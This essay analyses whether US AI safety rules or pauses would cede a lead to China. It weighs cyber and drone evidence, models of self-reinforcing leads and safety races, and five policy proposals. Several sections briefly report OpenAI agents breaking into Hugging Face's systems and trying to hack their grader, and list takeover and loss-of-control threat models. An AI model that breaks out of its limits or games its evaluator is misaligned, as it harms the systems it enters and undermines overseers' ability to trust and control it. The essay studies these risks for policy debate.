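The best evidence that a lead of a few months can matter comes from cyber operations, where models have already found real flaws. With access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in April 2026 than in all of 2025. The National Security Agency has used Mythos to find and patch flaws in the Pentagon's systems, according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026). Officials were also testing whether it could break into highly protected foreign networks.

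Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Communist Party could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone else had one. In Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, Anthropic's Chhabra puts the American lead at six to nine months and says having superior cyber capabilities for that long "really matters".

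This claim does well on Bauschard's first question, because it concerns a specific ability that works outside the tests. It is weaker on how long the advantage would last. A flaw is no use to an attacker once the defender has patched it, and a country a few months behind will soon have a model that can find many of the same flaws. But some organisations patch slowly, and an intruder who gets in during those months may stay for years, so even a short Chinese lead could do lasting damage.

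The United States seems to have a larger lead in AI hacking than in AI generally, judging by Kimi K3's poor results in the government cyberattack tests. If a Chinese developer published the weights of a better hacking model, American defenders could use it immediately, but criminals could too.

### Drones and other weapons

DroneXL (2026) reports that in January 2026 the Chinese army showed one operator directing 200 fixed-wing drones. According to Anthropic, the army also buys commercial Chinese AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. These systems exist, but a demonstration doesn't show how they would perform in combat. UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO's Technological Adolescence* quotes Amodei's fear of a "swarm of millions or billions of fully automated armed drones", which is a forecast. Anthropic's claim that a government could deploy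 a new capability in targeting or swarm coordination in "weeks, not years" is also a forecast.

An army could perhaps update its software in weeks if it already had the drones. Building more drones takes longer, and numbers can matter more than quality. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable* describes an example from a RAND study in which 950 cheap drones defeat 300 autonomous jets, even though each jet can kill nine enemy aircraft for every one lost. The numbers fit Lanchester's square law, a model from the First World War:

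fighting strength = quality × (number)²

The jets have a strength of 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones 1 × 950², or 902,500. If better AI raised each jet's effectiveness from 9 to 11, the jets would win, but only until the other side built about 50 more drones. China is strong in manufacturing, so its ability to build more drones could be dangerous even if America kept the best AI models.

*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026) advises the American military to use AI for mass, deception, cyber resilience and mission command (letting junior commanders decide how to carry out their orders). None of these uses obviously depends on being two months ahead at the frontier.

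### Research, repression and standards

Anthropic expects the leader in AI to research semiconductors, biotechnology and advanced materials faster, and so to pull ahead in those fields too. The strongest evidence that AI can speed up research is METR's estimate of the speedup at Anthropic, but that estimate concerns AI research. In other fields, developers also have to run experiments and build things. Amodei notes that a drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through regulators. A lead of a few months in designing drugs would matter little compared with that wait, unless regulators became much faster, as he wants.

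China already uses AI for repression. Anthropic describes state security agencies in Xinjiang combining facial recognition, biometric data and surveillance of communications. China has also exported such tools to other autocrats. AI is forecast to replace the human enforcers dictators have always needed, who sometimes refuse orders. "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me," Amodei wrote in an essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*.

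A year-old model may be good enough for a government to watch its own citizens, so an American lead of a few months would do little to protect people in China. If Chinese developers copy American models, slower American progress could even slightly delay Beijing's tools of repression. People elsewhere have more to fear from a Chinese lead, because Beijing might use it to coerce their governments.

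Anthropic also thinks that the political systems that build the most advanced AI will shape the rules for using it. Yet in its second scenario, China gains influence by selling second-tier models cheaply. RAND divides the competition into five races: to develop human-level AI, to turn AI into military power, to adopt it across the economy, to dominate the global market and to manage the risks. China could dominate the global market without building the best model. Cheap chips and data centres would probably help it do that more than an American testing rule would.

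### A lead that feeds itself

A few months could matter far more if AI improves itself. The leader's models would help to build better models, which would do the next round of research faster still, and a follower might never catch up. A simple formula shows the difference:

lead after t years = starting lead × e^(gt)

Here g is the rate at which the lead grows. It is negative if followers catch up by copying and investing, and positive if the leader's AI speeds up its own progress by more than followers can copy.

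| Growth rate of the lead, g | Six-month lead after five years | Four-month lead after five years |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 1.3 months | 0.9 months |
| 0 | 6 months | 4 months |
| 0.5 | 73 months | 49 months |

A two-month delay would change the US lead after five years by about two weeks if followers tend to catch up, but by two years if being ahead helps a country pull further ahead. The United States would still lead in both cases. But if leads do grow this way and a longer delay had put China in front, China's lead would grow instead, and this is when the China argument is strongest.

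The growth rates at the top and bottom of the table come from *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), which applies them to a gap in the quality of technology. Converting them to months is only an illustration. Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of a leader and a follower over 20 years, with gaps in technology, deployment and hardware that affect one another. In about half the runs, the leader's income grew to 100 times the follower's. In about a fifth, the two moved back towards parity, and in the rest, the leader ended up about 30 percent richer on average.

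Self-improving AI was present in 96 percent of the runs with a hundredfold gap. Once the leader was five times richer, the follower's strongest countermeasures prevented a hundredfold gap in only 12 percent of the runs with self-improving AI, compared with 93 percent of those without it.

The two sides moved back towards parity about as rarely after a three-month head start as after a 24-month one. The longer head start mostly widened the gap, raising the share of runs with a hundredfold gap from about 42 to 60 percent.

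These percentages depend on the range of assumptions Sytsma chose, so they aren't the odds of a permanent lead. He drew the growth rate evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, so about five eighths of the runs had self-improving AI from the start. For the upper limit, he assumed the leader would keep a quarter of the extra speed from automated research. If China copied more than this assumes, the American lead would grow more slowly, as would a Chinese lead that Americans could copy.

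Amodei writes that self-improvement is starting to happen across the industry, so this case isn't remote. However, Anthropic describes an ongoing contest in its scenarios and rejects the idea of a finish line where one side wins for good.

China would also have to hold a narrow lead with far fewer chips. Under Greenblatt's formula for the speed of research, a country whose rival has nine times its compute needs researchers, human and AI, who together do about six times as much work to keep pace. The AI researchers also need chips to run on, so a small lead in models would probably not be enough. A permanent Chinese lead is therefore more plausible after a long American pause, or large chip sales to China, than after a delay of a month or two.

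Bauschard points out that Amodei warns AI could escape human control, yet assumes when discussing China that the same systems will obey their government. Bauschard asks why the United States should expect to control AI if it becomes powerful enough to outweigh every other source of national strength. The same question applies to Beijing. Sytsma's model doesn't address it because the model assumes that the AI works as intended.

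### Factories, energy and deployment

National power also depends on things that no model supplies by itself. Bauschard points out that someone has to find the minerals for a drone, make its parts, generate the energy, train the engineers and move the finished weapon to the battlefield. Anthropic partly agrees. It credits China with abundant, cheap energy and thinks Beijing could make up for weaker models by putting them to use faster.

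The reply is that sufficiently capable AI could transform all these things. If 10 million geniuses worked on drone manufacture, as Amodei imagines, they might design better factories as well as better drones. But people or robots would still have to build the factories, and a rival only a few months behind could start copying the designs before many drones were built. The reply is much stronger if the lead is several years long or self-reinforcing.

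China's industrial strength also makes a Chinese lead more worrying than an American lead of the same length. If China had the best models, it could use them in its existing factories, while the United States would have to defend itself with weaker models and less capacity to build weapons.

How much harm a Chinese lead would do depends partly on how well Americans prepare for one. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a strategy called "AGI Rideout", based on the ideas that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled forces, so that an attacker would gain less from being first. Nobody can test this strategy against weapons that don't exist yet, but patching software now would help no matter which country ends up ahead.

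### Would a Chinese leader take fewer precautions?

Some evidence supports Amodei's fear that China would be less careful if it led in AI. According to Anthropic, only three of China's 13 top AI labs had published any safety test results as of 2025, and none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An assessment from April 2026 found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 refused requests about such weapons far less often than the best American models did. CAISI had found similar weaknesses in DeepSeek's models.

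This is good evidence that Chinese models are easier to misuse, but weaker evidence that Chinese developers are more likely to lose control of them. A model can refuse every question about weapons and still act against its developer's wishes. The worst known accident of this kind in 2026 was the Hugging Face break-in by OpenAI's agents, which also tried to hack the system that graded them. Amodei praises American companies' care, but in the same essay he admits that there have been similar, less severe incidents across the industry, including at Anthropic.

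The comparison isn't entirely fair to the American labs, which have the most capable agents and so meet new dangers first. Chinese companies may also have had accidents that they didn't disclose. Anthropic says that more researchers in China now worry about safety, but that their concern hasn't yet produced precautions as good as those at American labs. A Chinese lab in the lead would probably take fewer precautions against misuse, but it's much less certain that it would take fewer against loss of control.

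Keeping the American lead would give Americans time to prepare for the danger from careless developers in China, but it wouldn't remove that danger, because those developers would reach the same capabilities some months later. Amodei argues that well-built AI will be one of the best defences against carelessly built AI, and each month of lead gives defenders another month to use it, provided the American systems are themselves safe enough to trust.

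## What racing would cost

A Chinese lead could be dangerous, but trying to prevent one could be too. If American developers skip precautions to stay ahead and Chinese developers skip them to catch up, the winner may build a system that nobody can control. The fifth premise of the China argument compares a lost lead with the risk that a measure would reduce, and part of that risk comes from the race itself. In some formal models of such races, each side's best choice is to race, even though both would be better off if neither did.

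### A race between two teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, described a simple model that much later work builds on. It has three quantities:

- Capability, c, is how good a team is at building AI.
- The safety level, s, runs from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). It is also the chance that the team's AI works as intended if the team wins.
- Enmity, e, is how bad a team thinks a rival's safe win would be, compared with a disaster. At 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's win would be as bad as a disaster.

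Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the loser. A disaster is worth 0 to both.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by a gap of Δ. If the leader chooses a safety level of s, the follower can overtake only by choosing one just below s − Δ, which is then also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − e)s. The follower holds back as long as the second amount is at least as large as the first, so the safest level the leader can choose without losing the race is:

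s = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1

With an enmity of 0.8 and a gap of 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If the gap is 0.1, the safety level falls to 0.125, and the chance of disaster rises to 87.5 percent. At that gap, halving the enmity would double the safety level to 0.25.

A team that is barely ahead can't take many precautions without losing its lead, which supports part of the China argument. But with the wide gap, the leader gives up 0.5 for safety, more than its whole lead of 0.4. The follower could then win by taking almost no precautions, but it doesn't, because it would probably cause a disaster that it would suffer too. The leader has to keep its sacrifice for safety within its lead only when enmity is at its maximum of 1. Anyone who says that China would exploit every month of American delay is assuming that Beijing fears an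 American win about as much as a catastrophe.

Extra competitors make the race more dangerous. If enmity is 1 and each team's capability falls at random between 0 and 0.6, the average chance of disaster is 80 percent with two teams and 90 percent with five. Knowing more about capabilities can also increase the danger. If neither of two teams knew anyone's capability, including its own, the chance would be 70 percent rather than 80. A government that measures its lead so that it can give up some of it for safety could therefore make disaster more likely.

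Sharing the prize makes the race safer. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a promise by every competitor to donate part of its profits to good causes if it wins. If firms pledge half the prize and think the donations are 20 percent as bad for them as a disaster, enmity falls from 0.8 to 0.44, and the safety level at the narrow gap rises from 0.125 to 0.225. But the others have to trust the winner to pay, and Bova and colleagues admit that the winner might be powerful enough to disrupt the legal proceedings. Countries would find such a promise even harder to enforce.

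### When pausing pays

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, apply similar reasoning to two states trying to build superintelligence. Both states choose once, at the same time, whether to race or pause. A state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its AI. A state that pauses removes this risk from its own AI but is less likely to win.

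The result depends mostly on how bad each state thinks losing control would be. The table applies the formulas to a few sample cases. A cost of 2 means that losing control would do twice as much harm as a safe win would do good.

| Situation | Pausing pays if the rival pauses and the cost is above | Pausing pays even if the rival races and the cost is above |
|---|---|---|
| Two level states, winner takes all | 1.6 | 8.9 |
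| The same, with the outcome twice as uncertain | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Two level states, loser keeps 30 percent of the benefit | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| A leader with an 88 percent chance of winning if both do the same | 0 | 1.4 |
| That leader's rival | 3.6 | 16.4 |

In the first case, both states race if the cost is below 1.6, and both pause if it is above 8.9. In between, each would pause if it trusted the other to pause.

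The fourth and fifth rows are closer to the situation of the United States and China. If the cost is 2, the leader pauses and its rival races. The leader's chance of winning falls from 88 to 62 percent, while the chance of catastrophe falls from 15 to about 6 percent. American restraint would then help China, as in the China argument, but it would still be in America's interest.

Roussel and colleagues concede that there currently seems to be little room for a moratorium, but argue that it is growing because people increasingly fear losing control of AI. They cite open letters, American polls and new government safety institutes. Most of this evidence comes from the West and shows little about how Beijing would weigh the dangers of racing. Two of the seven researchers work for the Future of Life Institute, which wants superintelligence prohibited.

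Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much bleaker conclusion. Two countries are close to deploying human-level AI, and the first to do so takes the whole prize. If the AI is safe, with probability π, the prize is worth V. If it isn't, both countries suffer a catastrophe that costs D. Deployment itself costs I. The expected payoffs are:

deploying first = πV − (1 − π)D − I

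letting the rival deploy first = −(1 − π)D

The catastrophe appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a country compares them. Each country deploys as soon as πV is larger than I, however large D is. For example, if π is 0.8, I is 1 and D is 100, a country deploys once the prize is worth more than 1.25, although deployment has a positive expected value only above 26.25. Raising D to 1,000 increases the 26.25 to about 251 but doesn't change the 1.25. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". Nuclear deterrence works differently, because a country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive.

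A country has a further reason to hurry if it trusts its own precautions more than its rival's. If it thinks its AI has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 percent, deploying first is worth an extra 10 in this example, ten times the cost of deployment. Americans who fear that Chinese developers would be careless reason this way. Both countries will go faster if each thinks it is the more careful one.

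The catastrophe cancels out of the comparison only because Tan assumes that if one country waits, the other deploys anyway, at the same moment and with the same risk. The comparison leaves out the possibility that both wait while safety research continues. If the rival instead had only a 50% chance of deploying, waiting would avoid half the expected harm, and deploying would be the better choice only if the prize were worth more than 13.75. That threshold would rise with D, the size of the catastrophe.

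*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that continuously adjust their speed in response to each other. In this model, greater danger, faster safety research and more patience all make pacing more likely. But racing can still be stable when safety research advances almost as fast as AI can.

If the United States adopts a measure alone, the safest assumption is that China carries on. Tan's model then favours racing because waiting means certain defeat. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a clear leader can pause and still probably win. A country with a lead of four to eight months fits the Roussel model during a short delay, but Tan's during a long one.

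### Races between American companies

The United States would face some of these problems even if China had no AI industry. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three American companies as AI goes from automating machine learning engineering to outperforming human scientists in every field. Each company chooses how much of its compute to use for making models more capable, and a catastrophe at any one of them ruins all three.

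| What the companies do | Share of compute for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One slows to the pace of the full common rule | 0.06% at that company, 35% at the other two | About 20 months at the other two | 57% |
| A common rule allows at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| A common rule has no such limit | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

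The 75 percent figure is an assumption that Gan takes from the AI Futures Project. If the chance of catastrophe in a race is only 25 percent, the full common rule reduces it to about 4 percent.

Gan then asks why the companies go so fast. A racing company accepts another month of delay only if the month cuts its measure of accumulated danger by at least 0.083. Of that, 0.0025 comes from wanting the profits sooner, 0.005 from each company counting only a third of the danger it creates, and 0.075 from the contest, since arriving first improves a company's chance of winning the market. Under a common rule, only the 0.0025 applies.

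The contest looks so important partly because Gan chose its strength so that racing companies would spend half their compute on research. In the version with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, the contest accounts for less than half of the extra danger from racing, averaged over the two ways of calculating its share.

In Gan's model, the White House Accord doesn't slow the race, because each company gains as much from hurrying as before. But if audits led every company to raise the share of its compute used for safety from 5 to 25 percent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 54 percent. The companies would undo part of the benefit by raising their research share from 50 to 75 percent.

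The model leaves out foreign rivals. Its full common rule delays American AI by 51 months, many times the American lead over China. Even a 12-month delay would be too long unless China slowed as well. Gan also finds that companies would slow to the common pace if each published its research findings immediately, since nobody could get ahead. But Chinese developers could read those findings too.

### Experiments with people and language models

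The models assume that everyone calculates correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave. They paired 338 participants, who chose between Safe and Unsafe development in each round. A Safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an Unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and earned more points immediately. From the fifth round onward, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round.

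The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, but might then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the player's share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. In a race of average length, two players who always chose Safe would get 59 points each. Two who raced by always choosing Unsafe could expect about 61 points each if the maximum was 10 percent, but only about 7 if it was 90 percent.

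Participants in all three groups often chose Unsafe. Neither of the two main predictions the researchers had registered in advance came true. People facing a 90 percent maximum did not choose Unsafe less often than those facing 60 percent, and people's scores on a test of risk appetite did not predict their choices.

The finding in the title comes from a later, exploratory analysis. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often, and players who were ahead chose it less often. However, the effect of position was statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis, and it depended on the player's previous choice. The opponent's choice had a more reliable effect. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were nearly twice as high after the opponent had chosen it, other things being equal. This fits the idea that one side's racing encourages the other's, but confirming it would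 take a new experiment.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same game and a version for three to five players. The models had no common strategy. Some that chose Unsafe about equally often reacted quite differently to their opponents and to their position in the race. The models could often recall the rules but fail to keep track of the score, and describing the same game differently could change their choices. These results are a better guide to the weaknesses of language models as players than to how companies or countries behave.

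Even a perfect experiment of this kind would be weak evidence about states. The players knew exactly who was ahead, which governments can only estimate. A setback in the game hurt only the winner, but a loss of control over AI could hurt everyone. Players couldn't negotiate, attack each other, or inspect or steal each other's work. A state also includes officials, companies, soldiers and voters who want different things, and its leaders have months to take advice.

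### Losing control

OpenAI's agents did little damage when they broke into Hugging Face's systems in the summer of 2026, but Amodei thinks every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain why a race would make such accidents more likely. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before a stronger one replaces it, so they know less about safety when each new level of capability arrives.

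Supporters of racing reply that safety researchers need advanced models to study and to use as assistants. That is partly true, and it was a good objection to a pause in 2023. But faster progress also makes dangerous models arrive sooner, so it improves safety only if it speeds up safety research more than it speeds up the arrival of those models.

A race also makes safety tests less useful. Discovering a dangerous tendency in a new model achieves little if the company can't stop. Companies can still stop sometimes, as OpenAI's training delay in September showed, but a company would face much more pressure to continue if it believed a Chinese rival was a few weeks behind.

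Technical safety research addresses only some of the dangers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five:

1. AI with the wrong goals takes over.
2. A small group uses obedient AI to seize power.
3. A country starts a war to stop a rival from getting powerful AI.
4. A series of disruptions weakens society until it collapses.
5. People gradually hand so much over to AI that they lose control of their institutions.

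Suppose, for illustration, that these five dangers are independent and that each has a 3 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then about 14 percent. If racing raises each danger to 5 percent, that chance rises to about 23 percent, and eliminating the first danger would only lower it to about 19 percent. Much of the remaining risk has to be handled through laws, treaties and public debate, and faster AI doesn't speed up those processes by much.

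### War and sabotage

A country that expects to fall permanently behind in AI may attack while it still can. It has more reason to attack if the leading country can't convincingly promise not to use AI to dominate it. Such a promise would be hard to believe from a government that says it is racing for the power to dominate.

Rendall and colleagues argue that AI would also make it easier to misjudge the balance of power. Governments can count missiles and aircraft but have no comparable way to measure AI. Two governments might each conclude from the same evidence that it would win a war. One might not know that a secret cyberattack had already weakened its forces.

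A government might also fear that its rival's AI could find its submarines and mobile missile launchers, which protect its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence's efforts to find them. Even if he is right, frightened leaders could act in a crisis before they learned that he was.

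Taiwan is an obvious place for such a conflict because its factories make the chips that American AI companies need, and the research arm of *Foreign Policy* saw it as a possible target. A war could cut off chips to both the United States and China, but China would have less to lose because export controls already keep it from buying the best ones. Still, China would have little reason to take such a risk unless its leaders expected superintelligence soon and thought it would be decisive. Beijing's public plans are mostly about using AI in industry, which doesn't suggest that they do.

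Sabotage is a less extreme possibility. Dan Hendrycks, Alexandr Wang and Eric Schmidt have proposed a form of deterrence called mutually assured AI malfunction. Each country would threaten to use covert sabotage, cyberattacks or, as a last resort, missiles to disrupt any attempt by the other to build superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might gain some time but could become unstable. If better security stopped sabotage and cyberattacks, only missiles would be left, and a government might fire them at a data centre because it wrongly believed its rival was training a dangerous model there.

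These dangers complicate the case for a large American lead. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a wider gap lets the leader take more precautions, but the model leaves out that the gap could also frighten the follower into an attack. An American slowdown would make American systems safer even if it were secret, but it could calm that fear only if Beijing could see it.

### Backlash after an accident

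A serious accident could shrink the United States' lead more than a safety rule would. Bova and colleagues mention that a disaster could lead to a complete ban on the most powerful AI. American officials showed how quickly they can act when they briefly banned Anthropic's best models in June 2026. The public might support something much stricter, since 64 percent of Americans in a Future of Life Institute poll said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable.

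Suppose an accident would lead Congress to stop American frontier development for 12 months while China carried on. Counting only lost time, a rule that delayed American developers by three days would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of that accident by about one percentage point. A rule that delayed them by two months would have to lower it by about 17 points, which is a lot to expect. The prospect of such a halt is therefore a strong reason for precautions that cause little delay, but a much weaker reason for a long waiting period, unless the harm from the accident itself is also counted.

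An accident could also make the race worse. Tan argues that smaller disasters would not slow it down, because the winner would still expect to take everything. Some politicians would probably say the accident proved how dangerous the technology would be in Chinese hands. The Hugging Face incident had a more hopeful result, since Amodei gave it as one of his two reasons for asking companies to slow down.

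### The case against racing

Companies and countries can race hard without good reason. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that racing isn't clearly good for them even if they care only about themselves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make this case most fully. For most of their argument, they accept that human-level AI may come soon and that an enemy who controlled it would be a grave threat.

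The analysis starts from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, and lowers two of the payoffs. A race between both sides is worse than supporters of racing think, because of accidents and war. Winning alone is also less valuable, because a rival who is slightly behind can steal the winner's models or sabotage its data centres. The table gives one country's payoffs, with the original figure in brackets where it has changed.

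| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The country holds back | 3 | 0 |
| The country races | 3 (4) | 1 (2) |

If the rival holds back, a country no longer gains anything by racing. But if the rival races, the payoff is still 1 for racing and 0 for holding back. Racing is therefore never the worse choice and is sometimes the better one. The numbers are only meant to rank the outcomes, and any others with the same ranking would give the same result. The case against racing thus depends on a country's ability to influence what its rival does.

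Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree that this influence is essential. They consider it unrealistic to be certain that a rival will race no matter what, so they don't say what a country should do in that case. In their view, racing would convince the rival that it must race too. A country that holds back can also use agreements, inspections, sanctions and deterrence to keep its rival from racing.

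Supporters of racing can answer that the rival doesn't have to be certain to race. They need only believe that American restraint would have little effect on Beijing. The payoffs in the table show how much effect it would need. Let p be the chance that China holds back if the United States races, and q the chance that it holds back if the United States does. Restraint is better when:

3q > 1 + 2p

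If p is 20 percent, q has to be above about 47 percent, so American restraint would have to more than double the chance that China holds back. China has so far given no sign of being that responsive. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could point to signs that no race had begun, such as the free movement of researchers and the many open-weight frontier models. Since then, Chinese labs seem to have started keeping their best models private.

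This answer is weaker against a conditional agreement. If American limits took effect only once inspectors confirmed that China had adopted them too, the United States would end up with the outcome worth 0, holding back while China races, only if China cheated successfully. The answer also depends on the assumption that this outcome is the worst one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set aside the possibility that human extinction would be much worse than domination by a rival. If extinction would be much worse, and a second country in the race made it noticeably more likely, holding back could be the better choice even against a rival that never stops.

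## Applying the test to five proposals

The examples start from an American lead of seven months, Epoch AI's average up to the end of 2025. They then repeat the calculation for leads of four and eight months, the range that tests of released models support. Nobody has measured how much of the delay passes through to China, so most cells in the table give two results, the first assuming that none of it does and the second that half does. A minus sign means China is ahead.

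| Proposal | American delay | From a 4-month lead | From a 7-month lead | From an 8-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and testing law | 3 days | 3.9 / 3.95 | 6.9 / 6.95 | 7.9 / 7.95 |
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days: effect on full automation of AI research | 2 months | 2 / 3 | 5 / 6 | 6 / 7 |
| The same waiting period: effect on automation of most white-collar work | up to 5 months | −1 / 1.5 | 2 / 4.5 | 3 / 5.5 |
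| One-year pause by the United States alone | 12 months | −8 / −2 | −5 / 1 | −4 / 2 |
| One-year pause that China joins | 12 months | 4 | 7 | 8 |

For example, a two-month delay cuts a seven-month lead to five months (7 − 2) if none of the delay passes through to China, or to six months (7 − 0.5 × 2) if half of it does. Large chip sales change the lead itself, so they need a separate calculation.

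### Disclosure and testing duties

According to Alexander in Astral Codex Ten, laws like California's SB 53 require the biggest developers to publish a safety policy and the document that describes how their models should behave. The developers must not punish whistleblowers. They must also test whether a model could hack critical infrastructure or help make a biological weapon, and tell the government if it could.

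Alexander's estimate of 1 percent of training costs implies a delay of two or three days. The China argument fails here because that delay is tiny compared with the lead, at every lead and pass-through in the table. By his rule for converting compute into time, a law would have to add at least 47 percent to the cost of training, rather than 1 percent, to use up a four-month lead, and at least 96 percent to use up a seven-month one.

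If every lost month does equal harm, losing three days of a seven-month lead does about a seventieth of the harm of losing the whole lead. The law only has to prevent more harm than that to be worth the three days.

### A waiting period of 60 to 90 days

A waiting period would shorten the United States' lead over China by two to five months, which is enough to matter. If it starts with a seven-month lead, the United States stays ahead in every version of the proposal, so the dispute is about whether the added safety is worth the lost months. That depends on the argument's last premise, that a smaller lead is worse than the risk the measure reduces.

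The figure most likely to reverse the result is the lead. If the lead is four months and the delay grows to five, China ends up a month ahead if none of the delay passes through, and still ahead if less than 20 percent does. The lowest estimate of Kimi K3's lag was 1.2 months, and if that were the true lead, even a two-month delay could put China in front.

The rule's effect also depends on whether a company could sell a new model during the wait, which Amodei doesn't mention in the passage that Lifland quotes. If it could, a Chinese lab with fraudulent accounts could use the model for AI research before the company's own researchers could. Holding back the release until the wait ends would prevent this, though customers would get the model later.

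### A one-year pause by the United States alone

For a long pause, the result depends on whether China slows down because America does. The two countries end up level when the pass-through is:

k = 1 − L/d

For a twelve-month delay, this is about 42 percent if the lead is seven months, 67 percent if it is four and 33 percent if it is eight. The real figure is unknown, so nobody can say with confidence who would be ahead after the year.

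The pass-through would also probably fall during such a long pause. If it starts at 50 percent and falls in proportion to the remaining lead, China would draw level after about 9.7 months and could move ahead in the last 2.3 months of the pause. Even if the United States started eight months ahead, China would draw level after about 11 months. The table's second figures for this pause are therefore too favourable to the United States.

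But China would be working at the frontier with far less compute. If it had a ninth of America's compute and the same research labour, it would make less than one month of normal American progress in those 2.3 months. American companies might win that back soon after they resumed. The delay could also be shorter than the pause. If the government stopped only the largest training runs and this delayed American capability by six months, the United States would still be a month ahead even with no pass-through.

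People who make the China argument therefore have a fairly strong case that a full one-year pause would risk the lead. They are wrong that it would *only* help China, because it would also postpone the most dangerous systems. Without pass-through, China would reach a given capability seven months after American companies would have reached it without the pause, so the world would get seven extra months before anyone had it. China would be ahead for the last five months of the pause, which would add no further delay. If half the delay passed through, the world would get the full twelve months.

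### A slowdown joined by China

If both countries stop for a year, the American lead stays at seven months, so the argument holds only if China would refuse or cheat. Even Pause AI, which Alexander calls the most extreme group of this kind, says in the passage he quotes that it is "primarily asking for an international pause, enforced by a treaty".

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes how such a deal might work. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limited the size of training runs and restricted dangerous research, while people kept access to current, safe AI. The size of a training run would be measured in arithmetic operations, and inspectors would check compliance by tracking AI chips. Alexander notes that location tags on chips would help inspectors and also make smuggling easier to stop, so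 the United States would have a use for them even if the talks failed.

The outcome depends most on how much AI research China could do in secret. Suppose it hid a tenth of its AI chips and kept all its researchers working. Under Greenblatt's formula, research would run at 0.1^0.45, or about 35 percent, of its former speed, and China would gain about four months in a year. If only a tenth of its researchers could also work in secret, it would gain little more than one month. A seven-month American lead would survive either kind of cheating, but a four-month lead might not survive the first. If inspectors caught the cheating early, American companies could resume with most of their lead left.

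This calculation doesn't make China more likely to agree, but if American limits took effect only once China's did, China's refusal would not change the lead.

### Large chip sales to China

Selling chips isn't restraint, but it can shorten the lead much more than a safety law can. In the earlier illustration of total compute, the American advantage after a year was about 6.9 times with smuggling alone, and about 2.9 times with sales so large that the United States added only twice as much compute as China. By Alexander's rule, the difference is worth:

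(12 to 24) × log₁₀(6.9 / 2.9) ≈ 4.5 to 9 months

His rule gives a longer lead than the tests showed in 2025. If the rule is scaled down to match those results, the loss is just under four months. Either way, the loss would come only after Chinese companies had installed the chips and trained models on them. The next table uses the unscaled rule.

| Change | How much it shortens the lead |
|---|---|
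| Training costs 1 percent more | 2 to 3 days |
| Training costs 10 percent more | 2 to 4 weeks |
| H200 sales at the low end of the Institute for Progress estimate | 1 to 2 months |
| Sales that leave the US adding twice as much compute as China | 4.5 to 9 months |

The most uncertain number here is how many chips China would buy. Beijing has discouraged purchases, and if it kept doing so, permission to sell would change little. If China bought on the largest scale in the table, a seven-month US lead could shrink to two and a half months or disappear. If two and a half months remained, a two-month waiting period would leave the United States only about two weeks ahead.

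The large sales would shorten the lead almost 90 times as much as a 1 percent rise in training costs. The ratio doesn't depend on how many months a tenfold compute advantage is worth, because both estimates use the same conversion. Someone who rejects SB 53 because it helps China should therefore oppose these sales much more strongly. They could support the AI OVERWATCH Act, which has sponsors from both parties, according to LegiScan's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026).

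One reply is that sales keep China dependent on American chips. A person can consistently hold this view and oppose SB 53 if they would accept a shorter lead now because they expect Huawei to be weaker later. But they need evidence that Chinese chipmakers would catch up much sooner without the sales. Alexander doubts they would, because China has a long record of buying foreign technology and then making its own. And if dependence on American chips holds China back, Chinese labs' dependence on American *models* should too, so an American delay would shrink the lead by less.

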